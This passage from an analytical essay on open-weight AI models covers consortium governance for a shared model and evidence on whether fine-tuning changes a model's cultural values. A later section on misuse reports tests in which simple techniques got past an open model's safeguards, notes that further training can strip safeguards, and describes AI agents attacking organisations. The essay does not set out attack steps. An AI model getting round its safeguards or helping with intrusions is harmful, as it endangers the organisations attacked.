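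The same reasoning could weaken a joint project. Once India has paid for BharatGen, it gains from a shared model only to the extent that the model is better than BharatGen. National programmes also compete with the consortium for researchers and processors. But they train the people and collect the data that a consortium needs, and without them a country would have little to contribute.

### What Tapestry has secured

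The AI Alliance announced in June 2026 that BharatGen had agreed to anchor India's part in Tapestry and help lead its work on distributed training. The consortium also includes Monash University, Stony Brook University and the companies Flower Labs and Aitomatic. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, joined for the stage that began in September.

These partners' first training result was far below frontier scale. The roadmap makes the frontier-scale stage depend on "compute, data, and capital thresholds", but doesn't give the amounts. If partners knew the thresholds and bound themselves to contribute once others had met them, the roadmap would work like the conditional pledge described above. So far, it mentions memoranda of understanding and initial sponsors, which are much weaker commitments.

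Anthony Annunziata, who chairs the AI Alliance and works at IBM, told the Paris workshop that the main difficulty was designing the collaboration, not a lack of capacity. The institutions in the room held a good deal of data, computing and talent between them. But a university's processors already have users, who will object if the consortium takes half the processors for three months. Annunziata also named computing and funding among the project's four obstacles; the other two were data, and people and governance.

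Contributors need a reason to pay for something that others will get free. The AI Alliance offers them recognition, access to improved base models, the right to build on them, a voice in governance, and a possible commercial return. If Tapestry publishes its base model under an open licence, everyone will be able to use it and build on it. Influence would then be the main benefit reserved for paying members. Selling influence may be the best way to fund Tapestry, but it is awkward for a project meant to stop a few rich organisations from controlling AI.

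### Who decides what enters the base

Tapestry's organisers call their answer "anti-capture". Christopher Nguyễn, the project's chief architect, warned the Paris workshop, "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you." He wants the system's design to protect members so that they don't have to rely on promises or contracts. Members would own the models they derive from the shared base, and maintainers could reverse harmful changes to that base, as Dean Wampler proposed.

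Ownership protects a member's own model well. If the consortium makes a bad decision in March, Vietnam can keep using the February base model and its own Vietnamese version. Ownership helps Vietnam less with the next base model, because all the members share it and somebody has to decide how much Vietnamese text goes into it.

The power to undo a change is also limited. Suppose maintainers discover in round 30 that a contribution from round 10 was faulty. They can subtract it from the weights, but partners calculated the changes in rounds 11 to 30 from weights that already included the fault. To remove its influence completely, the consortium would have to return to the weights from round 9 and repeat 21 rounds of training. A member that wanted its archive removed for legal reasons could force everyone to retrain in the same way. Hector Liu, who works on the K2 models in the United Arab Emirates,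 therefore urged the partners to keep records that link each saved version to its training data. These records would show how far back the consortium had to go, but somebody would still have to pay for the retraining.

The AI Alliance says the consortium has a work group to turn its principles into rules for making decisions, participating and preventing capture, but its work groups are still provisional. The consortium plans to take contributions from everywhere and have a central team combine them. That team will have a lot of power, whatever its formal authority, because a small partner will find it hard to prove that a rejected update was good.

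The AI Alliance's general rules predate Tapestry but give some idea of how Tapestry might work. The Alliance consists of two American non-profits, each with a board that controls money and legal matters. Project leaders make the daily decisions, which should be "community-driven" in projects the Alliance runs itself. Every project must disclose where its code, data and funding come from. To become a full member and take part in overall governance, an organisation must commit to being an anchor sponsor of a major part of the programme. Individual researchers can contribute without full membership.

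If Tapestry copied this arrangement, large sponsors would have the most formal power. Giving each institution one vote would be fairer to small countries, but India might hesitate to supply most of the processors if a group of universities could outvote it. Requiring approval from both a majority of members and the members who supply most of the computing would protect each side but cause more deadlocks. Tapestry's organisers planned to set up its first governing structure and legal entity in autumn 2026, and they will have to choose among such rules before anyone commits large sums.

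That entity's location also matters, because an American order like the one that shut down Fable 5 might stop an American non-profit from accepting foreign contributions or publishing the next version.

### What happens when a member leaves

Tapestry's technical website lists a "right to exit" among the things that countries, companies and individuals need from AI infrastructure. Under the AI Alliance's usual licence for model weights, Apache 2.0, a departing member could keep the current base and go on changing it. The same licence works in the other direction. Contributors keep ownership of what they submit but grant everyone permission to use it, so a member that left in anger couldn't take its contribution out of the shared model. (The boards can approve a different licence, for instance because of a concern about safe use.)

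In open-source software, unhappy contributors can fork a project by copying its code and starting a rival. A small group can do this, so the threat keeps maintainers accountable. A base model is just as easy to copy, but the new group then has to pay for its own training. If ten equal partners split into two groups of five, each group has half the computing power and will probably produce a weaker model than the ten would have together.

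A threat to leave is also much stronger from some members than from others. If one partner supplies 60% of the computing, its departure could end the project, while losing a partner that supplies 1% would make little difference. The others would have good reason to give the large partner what it wanted, even if each member had one vote. No arrangement of weights and licences can prevent this kind of capture. The best protection is to have several large contributors, so that the project could survive the loss of any one of them.

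### Do open weights leave power where it was?

Even a well-governed shared model would run on hardware owned by others. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that open models largely leave power with those who already had it, because a few companies still control the chips, cloud services and data.

Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI estimates that a government would have to spend about $38 billion upfront to build its own gigawatt data centre.

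The distribution of open models may also become more concentrated. The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia is also in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, which makes open models. Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's chips. Users will have to trust that promise, which is the sort of dependence Nguyễn wants to avoid, but they could fairly easily move copies of the models to another site.

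LeCun accepts part of the objection. When he launched Tapestry, he said that the infrastructure, data and design decisions behind today's open-weight models remain concentrated: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process." Joint training would give more institutions a say in the data and design, but it wouldn't change who makes the chips.

The best reply is that open weights let users leave a provider, even if they don't give users equal power. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* makes the general case that broader access can help offset the power of the few providers on which universities, small companies and civil-society groups would otherwise depend. If a hospital runs Qwen on a rented server and the cloud company doubles its price, the hospital can move its fine-tuned model to another host. If it owns the server, it can keep working even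 if its suppliers refuse to deal with it. Customers who stay with closed models may benefit too, because a credible alternative makes it easier to negotiate.

Such an alternative can sometimes run on a consumer graphics card instead of in a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to do this matched frontier performance within a year. Performance a year behind the frontier may be enough for a clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes, and a model the clinic has downloaded will do that job as well in 2030 as it does today.

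The objection and the reply are therefore about different kinds of power. Open weights make it harder for a supplier to cut off or overcharge its customers, but they do little to change who can afford to build the next model or who gets the newest chips first.

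## Does fine-tuning make a shared model reflect different cultures?

A country that can't afford to build the next model may still be able to fine-tune one it downloads. LeCun's argument depends on this, because he expects fine-tuning to supply most of the variety among assistants. Project Tapestry, which the AI Alliance describes as "a shared base for many sovereign futures", also depends on it. On its page for the *Sovereign Alignment Work Group*, the Alliance calls adapting that base Tapestry's "primary differentiator".

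Good evidence shows that further training can teach a model a language and facts about a country, but the evidence that it can teach values is much weaker. In Tapestry's own tests, training on Arabic articles about subjects such as religion and family moved a model's survey answers slightly towards Egypt's, but the project found no significant change in the model's behaviour.

### Language, knowledge and values

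An assistant helping a couple in Cairo plan their wedding needs to know Arabic, what happens at an Egyptian wedding, and in what order. *AI models are becoming cultural archives*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, uses examples like this one to argue that culture often consists of procedures, which a list of trivia misses. If the bride's father objects to the guest list, the assistant's advice will also imply a view about how much his wishes should count. A model could write perfect Arabic and describe every custom correctly, but still give the advice it would give a couple in California.

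A model's fluency in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well it reflects the culture. Many users surveyed by the Canadian AI company Cohere for *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) said that they had to switch to English to use AI, and that its answers fell short because it didn't understand their culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the position a model treats as neutral changes with the language of the prompt, but that no language leaned consistently in one direction. The two languages furthest apart on one topic were closer together on others, or swapped sides.

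### How researchers measure values

Researchers usually measure a model's cultural values against the World Values Survey, whose interviewers have asked people about religion, family, politics and trust since the 1980s. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and treat its answers as those of one more country. IT Brief New Zealand describes an early study of this kind, which compared a model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

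The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind it: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, attitudes to homosexuality, attitudes to abortion, an index of personal autonomy, and an index of "post-materialism" (roughly, a preference for free speech and participation over order and economic security). Factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to rise and fall together, turns the ten indicators into two scores.

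The vertical score runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The horizontal score runs from survival values, such as security, conformity and distrust of others, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. A country's place on the map is the average of its respondents' scores. In the 2023 edition, Egypt scores −0.85 on the vertical axis and −2.23 on the horizontal one, far towards the survival end. To place a model, researchers ask it the ten questions and apply the same formulas to its answers.

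The map is better supported for people than for models. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that independent studies of people have recovered similar dimensions at different times. But *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some of the survey's questions, such as those about signing petitions or being happy, concern people's experience more than their values, and a model has no such experience. Values also change over time, and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) finds that models represent differences between nations better than changes within them.

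Another difficulty is that a model's answers are unsteady. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten questions to 12 models and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when researchers repeat the same prompt, σ_prompt is how much it varies when they reword the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the models differ from one another. On a ten-point question, a model might vary by 0.6 on repetition and by 1.0 with rewording, while the models differ from each other by 1.2. The ratio is then 1.33, so the noise is larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect. (Adding the two kinds of noise is a cautious choice. Combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares would give 0.97.)

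The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad could score. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. These results make it hard to say that one model is more Swedish than another. They don't rule out a cultural lean that all the models share, because a shared lean adds nothing to σ_culture.

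### Where current models stand

Nguyen and Ahmad did find that, under neutral instructions, all ten models they could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, including four from Chinese developers. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on that axis and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.38, both very far from Egypt. The other two models refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, a small Llama, would not answer questions about homosexuality or abortion. Most of the twelve were small or old, so their exact positions are weak evidence about the best models of December 2026.

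A developer's nationality therefore doesn't determine a model's values. Vincent Caldeira of Red Hat makes the same point in FutureCIO's *Tapestry, a potential solution to build culturally-diverse open models for APAC* (2026). He cites a study in which most models clustered culturally near North America regardless of which country had tuned them, and he attributes this to the training data.

The developer's later training may add to the effect. Anthropic trains Claude partly on written principles that it calls a constitution. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* argues that if the writers of such principles belong to the culture that already dominates the training data, the principles may entrench its biases. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, Claude refused more questions, but its answers expressed the same values.

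### What further training does for language and knowledge

Singh, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Nanda Family*, adapted two of Meta's Llama models to Hindi. The original models split each Hindi word into 2.61 tokens on average, compared with 1.35 for English, so Hindi took more computation to process. The researchers added 25,600 Hindi entries to the vocabulary, which lowered the Hindi average to 1.19. They then froze the existing layers to help preserve what the models had learned, inserted a new layer after every four, and trained on 65 billion tokens of Hindi and an equal amount of English. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on instructions and safety examples in both languages.

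The larger Nanda model, with 87 billion weights, compares with Meta's own chat version of Llama as follows:

| Test | Nanda-87B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Indian medicine, finance, farming and law, in Hindi | 47.1% | 42.6% |
| General knowledge exam (MMLU) translated into Hindi | 50.1% | 63.9% |
| Harmless responses to culturally sensitive Hindi prompts | 93.4% | 68.9% |
| Preferred answers to 80 open-ended questions in Hindi | 57 | 12 |
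| Preferred answers to the same 80 questions in English | 2 | 67 |

(GPT-4o judged the open-ended answers. The remaining ones were ties.)

The adapted model writes much better Hindi and answers questions about India better, but it does worse on the translated general exam. It is also much worse at English conversation, although Singh and colleagues report that it scored about the same as Llama on English multiple-choice tests. The adapted model is the better choice for a Hindi-speaking farmer, but a ministry that wants one assistant for everything may need to keep the original model as well.

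Cultural content is scarcest in the data used in the later stages of training. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label whether 5.6 million samples from ten datasets had cultural content. About 65% of the samples in a set of web pages for pretraining did, compared with 12% in a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, 18% in one for aligning them with preferences, and under 1% in one for teaching them to reason. The drop is probably real, since the later datasets contain so much mathematics and science, but its size is uncertain because small languages made up a far larger share of the pretraining sample than of the web, and human labellers often disagreed about what counts as cultural.

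When Sahu and colleagues added their labels to training data, models did better on tests of cultural knowledge and kept their general abilities. Adding more languages to a dataset widened the range of places it covered but didn't raise the share of cultural content. The source of the data mattered more. In the Aya dataset, for which a large community of contributors wrote prompts in their own languages, 68% of samples were cultural. In all these datasets, most of the cultural material is facts and references, and much less is about social norms or preferences. This may be why models are better at cultural trivia than at giving advice about family conflicts.

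### The Egypt experiment

Values are the hardest of the three to change. In *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (2026), GitHub user jneums, a Tapestry contributor, tested whether continued pretraining can change them.

The experiment used two sets of articles from Arabic Wikipedia. One covered religion, law, family, civic life and ethics, and the other covered neutral subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics. The sets were about the same length, and jneums removed articles that repeated the survey's wording. A separate copy of a model trained on each set, and both copies then answered the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map in several phrasings. If the copy trained on the value-laden articles moved further towards Egypt on the map, the Arabic language alone could not explain the difference.

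To detect small changes, jneums weighted each possible answer by the probability the model gave it. Suppose three answers count as −1, 0 and 1, and the model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Its score is −0.30. If training changes the probabilities to 52%, 30% and 18%, the score becomes −0.34, even though the most likely answer is the same. Egypt's scores are −0.34 and −0.89 on the experiment's scale, which divides the published map scores by 2.5.

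The test had a preregistered pass rule, meaning that jneums fixed it before the results came in. A safety condition joined it after the fifth run. To pass, a run had to meet all of these conditions:

- The value-laden text moves the model at least 0.05 towards Egypt.
- It moves the model further than the neutral text does, by at least two standard deviations (z ≥ 2, where z is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across repetitions).
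- The model's general knowledge stays within a set limit of its starting level.
- The share of harmful requests that the model refuses falls by no more than 0.10.

| Run | Model | Main change | Value-laden minus neutral | z | Shift towards Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Small trials, survey in English | 0.019 | 1.41 | −0.029 |
| 3 | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Larger model, more text | 0.028 | 0.75 | 0.023 |
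| 4 | Same | Survey in Arabic | 0.140 | 1.54 | 0.035 |
| 5 | Same | More text | 0.080 | 7.26 | 0.003 |
| 6 | Same | Newly collected text | −0.008 | −0.29 | Away |
| 7 | Same | Four samples of the text | 0.040 | 0.91 | −0.034 |
| 8 | Same | More text, longer training | 0.108 | 1.15 | −0.021 |
| 9 | Same | Steadier training method | 0.088 | 2.89 | 0.057 |
| 10a | Same | Check on writing style | 0.086 | 2.12 | 0.057 |
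| 10b | Qwen3-4B base | No instruction tuning | 0.032 | 3.02 | 0.051 |
| 11 | Qwen3-4B base | Four samples of the text | 0.051 | 3.0 | 0.039 |
| 11 | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | Four samples of the text | About 0 | 0.0 | – |

The fifth run gave an apparently strong result, with a z of 7.26, but all three of its repetitions used the same articles. They could therefore show how consistent the measurement was, but not how much the effect varied between articles. When jneums collected new articles for run 6, the effect vanished. Run 7 repeated the test on four samples of the text, and the effect varied between samples by about as much as its average size.

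In run 8, training on neutral text damaged one of the copies so badly that its general knowledge score fell from 0.79 to 0.08. Some of the apparent cultural effect could therefore have come from this damage. A gentler training method fixed the problem in run 9, and the value-laden text still had an effect. Run 9 failed only because the model refused 88% of harmful requests after training, down from 100%.

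The result might also have come from style, since articles on ethics are discursive and articles on mathematics are terse. For run 10, jneums added a third set of articles on neutral but discursive subjects such as history and biography. Training on these moved the model slightly away from Egypt, much as the mathematics articles did, so style is an unlikely explanation. In the same run, jneums also tested the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has had no instruction tuning. It passed on every condition, though its shift of 0.051 barely cleared the threshold. Egypt's position was also only an estimate, which jneums had made by eye from the published map.

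Run 11 used Egypt's exact published scores and four samples of the text. On the base model, value-laden text moved the answers 0.051 ± 0.017 further towards Egypt than neutral text did, but the shift from the starting point was 0.039, below the required 0.05, so the run failed. The instruction-tuned model showed no effect.

This is an honest and unusually well-documented experiment, and it gives some reason to think that the content of the text matters, but the effect is tiny. A model with no preferences would score near zero on both axes, about 0.95 from Egypt, so a shift of 0.039 would cover roughly 4% of that distance. The evidence is also weaker than a z of 3.0 suggests. Each sample in run 11 contained about 70% of the same pool of articles, so any two samples overlapped heavily. And jneums changed the model, the survey language, the amount of text and the training method along the way,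 which made a good result more likely to arise by chance.

But the experiment was a weak test of what a national programme could do. It used fewer than a million tokens in each set, while Nanda's developers used 65 billion tokens of Hindi. Arabic Wikipedia also isn't especially Egyptian, since people from Morocco to Iraq write it, and an encyclopaedia article about Islamic law describes values more than it expresses them. Training on Egyptian novels, advice columns and court judgments might have more effect.

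### Survey answers and behaviour

A model that answers a questionnaire as Egyptians do might still give the couple in Cairo the advice a Californian would give. jneums also gave the models everyday situations, asked them to write what they would do, and used a second model to match each reply to the closest of several predefined actions. In run 5, none of the training texts changed how the models behaved in these situations. In run 10, the base model's behaviour moved 0.067 towards Egypt, a little more than its survey answers did.

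In September 2026 the AI Alliance reported that continued pretraining on cultural text had changed a model's survey answers but had not significantly changed its behaviour in open-ended use. It listed this result under "What didn't work" and made closing the gap one of three goals for the autumn. The heading slightly overstates the evidence, since a noisy test can miss a small but real change. Still, the project relies on adapting models to local values, and it has not yet shown that its method changes anything users would notice.

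Tests that put models in concrete situations support this caution. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) turns survey questions into 600 dilemmas. For example, a question about how important religion is becomes one about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. The three small models tested, including a version of Qwen3-4B, gave more secular and self-expressive answers to the dilemmas than to the direct questions. Surveys may therefore understate how far a model's values are from those of a traditional society.

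### Prompting as a cheaper method

Anyone can also try to change a model's values without training, by telling it which country to speak for. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this with four models on 101 survey questions, across 13 combinations of language and country. They measured the gap between a model's answers and those of real respondents on a scale from 0 to 1.

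Asking in the local language alone slightly widened the gap for three of the four models. Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a certain country narrowed it from 0.343 to 0.336, and asking the model to answer as a person from that country narrowed it from 0.344 to 0.313. Asking GPT-5.4 to forecast how such a person would answer worked best, reducing the gap to 0.270. Forecasting also worked best for Gemini and Qwen, while Claude did about equally well with all the prompts that named a country. Egypt was among the countries with the largest improvements. Answers about religion and gender roles improved most, while questions about trust in institutions and democracy remained difficult.

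The advantage of forecasting suggests that models contain more information about other cultures' values than their answers reflect. But an assistant that can predict what most Egyptians think about divorce won't necessarily use that information when a user asks for advice.

In the Egypt experiment, telling the model to answer as an Egyptian, without fine-tuning it, clearly beat fine-tuning in runs 2, 3, 6 and 7. The two methods tied in run 9, and fine-tuning did slightly better on the base model in run 10. At this scale, a sentence of instructions worked about as well as days of fine-tuning on expensive processors, or better. This weakens the case for open weights, because customers of closed models can write such instructions too. Advocates of open weights can answer that the supplier of a closed model may still withdraw it, and that a prompt can't draw on an archive the model wasn't trained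 on.

Open weights allow a method that closed services rarely offer. Dang and colleagues changed models' values without retraining by adding a fixed list of numbers to their internal calculations. Some models responded much more than others. Moving a model along one axis of the map also tended to move it along the other, much as the two kinds of values are correlated in people. A government might therefore find it hard to make an assistant more traditional about religion without also making it less tolerant.

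### A nation is not one culture

All these methods aim at a country's average, but Egypt has Coptic Christians, secular Cairenes and conservative villagers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested whether models preserve such differences. The study gave models short descriptions of real survey respondents from 12 countries, including their age, religion and general outlook, and asked how each would answer. It then compared the spread of the models' answers within each country with the spread of the people's:

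spread retained = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on survey data raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the standard deviation of its answers was only half that of people's answers. For Nigeria it was 11%, even though the descriptions given to the model showed that the respondents were different people. For Western, rich and democratic countries it was 70% to 87%. Making the model choose answers more randomly hardly helped, and rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution of people's answers made that model's answers much less varied.

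Part of the accuracy gain came from the model learning each group's most common answer. Always giving the most common answer in each country would score 63.2%, higher than any model in the study, but would erase all disagreement within each country. Ziaei used only six test questions, and simulating a survey isn't the same as talking to a user. Still, a ministry that fine-tunes a model on "Nigerian values" could easily produce one that gives stereotyped answers.

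Advocates can reply that a country can have more than one version. Churches, unions and regions could each tune their own, which fits LeCun's comparison with a varied press. The best-known example of a community doing such work is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. It asked speakers of te reo Māori to record phrases and trained speech recognition tools on the recordings. It decides who may use the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires any use to benefit Māori.

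Te Hiku's language tools show that a small community can collect data that large companies lack, and that its members will contribute when they trust the organisation asking. The tools don't test whether a chatbot can take on Māori values. They also show a tension within the case for openness, because a community that insists on guardianship may not want its recordings, or a model trained on them, released under a licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose.

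### Adaptation as censorship

A government can describe censorship as adaptation to local values. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. If Tapestry gives each country the right to its own version, some governments will use that right to remove their critics' views from the model.

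Censorship may also be easier than cultural representation. A government mainly needs the model to refuse certain topics, which fine-tuning is good at, whereas representing Egyptian values requires the model to weigh a great many situations differently. In the Nanda models, safety training that drew on Indian culture helped raise the share of harmless responses to sensitive Hindi prompts from 69% to 93%, a far larger change than any in the Egypt experiment. That training had a benign aim, but the same technique would work for making a model refuse to discuss banned opposition parties.

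Open weights also help people undo censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions Chinese censors suppress. A dissident with a good laptop can run a small uncensored model offline, which no closed service permits. Governments can also press closed suppliers to censor, and customers of those suppliers can't retrain the model. So openness makes censorship harder to enforce on people with the skill and equipment to avoid it, but most citizens would probably use whatever assistant came with their phone or their school.

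Censorship can get into a model even when nobody intends it. People who fear their government may not tell an interviewer what they really think, and a model fine-tuned to match their survey answers will reproduce that self-censorship.

### Do derivatives of one base stay alike?

Indirect evidence so far suggests that models tuned from one base would start close together and stay fairly close. Models from separate companies already give similar answers, and the Egypt experiment changed its model only slightly. A direct test would compare Indian, Egyptian and Swedish assistants tuned from one base with three assistants built on different bases.

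Joint training could make the problem worse, because averaging an Egyptian partner's changes with a Swedish partner's may cancel the effect each had on the model's values. To study this, jneums wrote a program that trains one copy per culture, averages the copies into a new base, and tracks whether the cultures remain distinct over several rounds. So far it has run only on a toy model, and the results are not meaningful. Tapestry's partners would keep their own versions outside the average, so the cancellation would affect the shared model more than the versions they use themselves.

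The best reply to the worry about sameness is that much of it comes from later training rather than the base model. Ziaei followed a Llama model from its base version through each stage that turned it into a chat assistant. The base version's answers had 1.22 times the spread of people's answers, and instruction tuning cut that to 0.59 times while barely improving accuracy. The base version's extra variety was not just random error, since its distribution of answers was closer to people's than any other model's in the study. In the Egypt experiment, too, cultural text affected the base model but not the instruction-tuned one.

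If this pattern holds for larger models, a country should start from the base version and do the later training itself, with its own people writing the examples and judging the answers. That costs more than fine-tuning a finished assistant, and it is possible only if the developer releases the base version. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models only in finished form.

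## Do downloadable models make serious misuse more likely?

Releasing a base version lets a country do its own later training, but it also lets anyone else do so, including people who want help breaking into a hospital's computers. Critics of open release worry about such people, and events have partly confirmed their concern. By November 2026, British officials were seeing attackers use open models as well as illegally resold access to closed ones. There is less evidence on biological weapons, and nobody has publicly tied such an attack to an open model, but the possible harm is far greater and harder to undo.

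### What a developer gives up

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave an early full statement of the critics' case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had brought large benefits, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release. A developer can't recall weights once people have copied them, and it can't see what people do with the copies. Anyone with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further.

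Three years later AISI, which uses open models in its own safety research, makes the same points about current open models. In practice there may be few safeguards to remove, since those on recent open models barely hindered AISI's tests.

Closed models aren't secure either. Users find ways around their safeguards, criminals resell access to them, and a spy might steal the weights. But a company that learns of a new workaround can block it for every customer the next day. Z.ai could publish a corrected GLM-5.3 just as quickly, but criminals who had already downloaded the old version could keep using it.

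Making a model downloadable removes less monitoring than critics sometimes imply. GLM-5.3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer, so many people use it through a hosting company, which can keep logs and close accounts. But a careful attacker will choose a host that does neither, or rent processors and run the model privately.

A developer that is unsure how dangerous its model is has a reason to delay releasing the weights, because it can still publish them later but nobody can reverse a release. However, honest users go without the model during the delay. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

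### Marginal risk

Permanence matters only if the release gives attackers something they didn't already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They complained that many warnings about open models described things a criminal could already do with a search engine. What matters for a decision about release, in their view, is the marginal risk:

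marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

They proposed six steps for assessing it. Applied to ransomware, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment, the steps are roughly these:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what the model would do for them.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how often such attacks succeed with the tools criminals already have.
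3. Describe the existing defences, such as backups, software updates and the police.
4. Look for evidence that the open model lets attackers do more than those tools, including closed models.
5. Ask how easily hospitals could defend themselves against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

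The answer depends heavily on which other models exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals try to attack hospitals each year, and that 2% succeed without a capable model and 5% succeed with one. A developer is about to release such a model.

| What criminals have before the release | Successful attacks without it | With it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
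| A closed one, which 300 of them can reach through resellers | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| An equally good open one | 50 | 50 | 0 |

(In the middle row, 5% of 300 criminals and 2% of the other 700 succeed, which makes 15 + 14.)

Releasing the same weights can add 30 attacks a year or none. The number also depends on timing. If another company would have released an equally capable model four months later, being first adds 10 attacks instead of 30. Open developers can fairly use this argument when several of them are close in capability, as the Chinese laboratories are.

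But companies can also use this argument to justify a series of releases that nobody would have accepted all at once. Suppose three companies publish models in turn, and each model raises the criminals' success rate by one percentage point. Each adds 10 attacks, and together they add 30. The last company can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than what was already public, because the first two had released theirs. Someone therefore has to measure the total risk from open models as well as the risk each one adds.

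### Hacking ability in tests

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, is the best test of the critics' case so far. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model could find vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and write exploits (programs that use those flaws to break into a computer) without human help.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported on Anthropic's own tests and concluded that GLM-5.3, an open model, now had much the same ability as Mythos Preview. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past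 those of the protected Claude models.

Anthropic sells closed models to customers who could use GLM-5.3 for less than a third of the price, so it would profit if people came to see open models as dangerous. It also chose the techniques it tried on Claude, and their failure doesn't prove that no others would work. In June the US government had worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Other testers agree with much of Anthropic's account. Twelve days earlier, as Fasano and colleagues note, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI had also found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing exploits. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular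 had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Three out of thirteen is also a reason not to exaggerate the risk. Open models are better at some parts of an attack than at others. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 beats Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test built from real software flaws, but it did worse than Western models on other security tests, as SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes.

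AISI uses a harder test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated network has no human defenders, and nothing happens when an attacker sets off an alert, so a real company should be harder to attack.

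A model's price may matter as much as its capability. A long attempt at one of these simulated attacks cost AISI's testers about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but a criminal who wants to attack a thousand small businesses may prefer it.

GLM-5.3 also shows that developers can add hacking ability without the expense of training a new base model. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to more training on top of that base, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A well-funded group could presumably train already public weights further in a similar way. Testing a model at release therefore gives only a lower limit on what attackers might eventually get it to do.

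### Attacks on real organisations

Attacks on real targets rose in the autumn. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by AI agents since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs that security professionals had written to test their own networks, and ran them on "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

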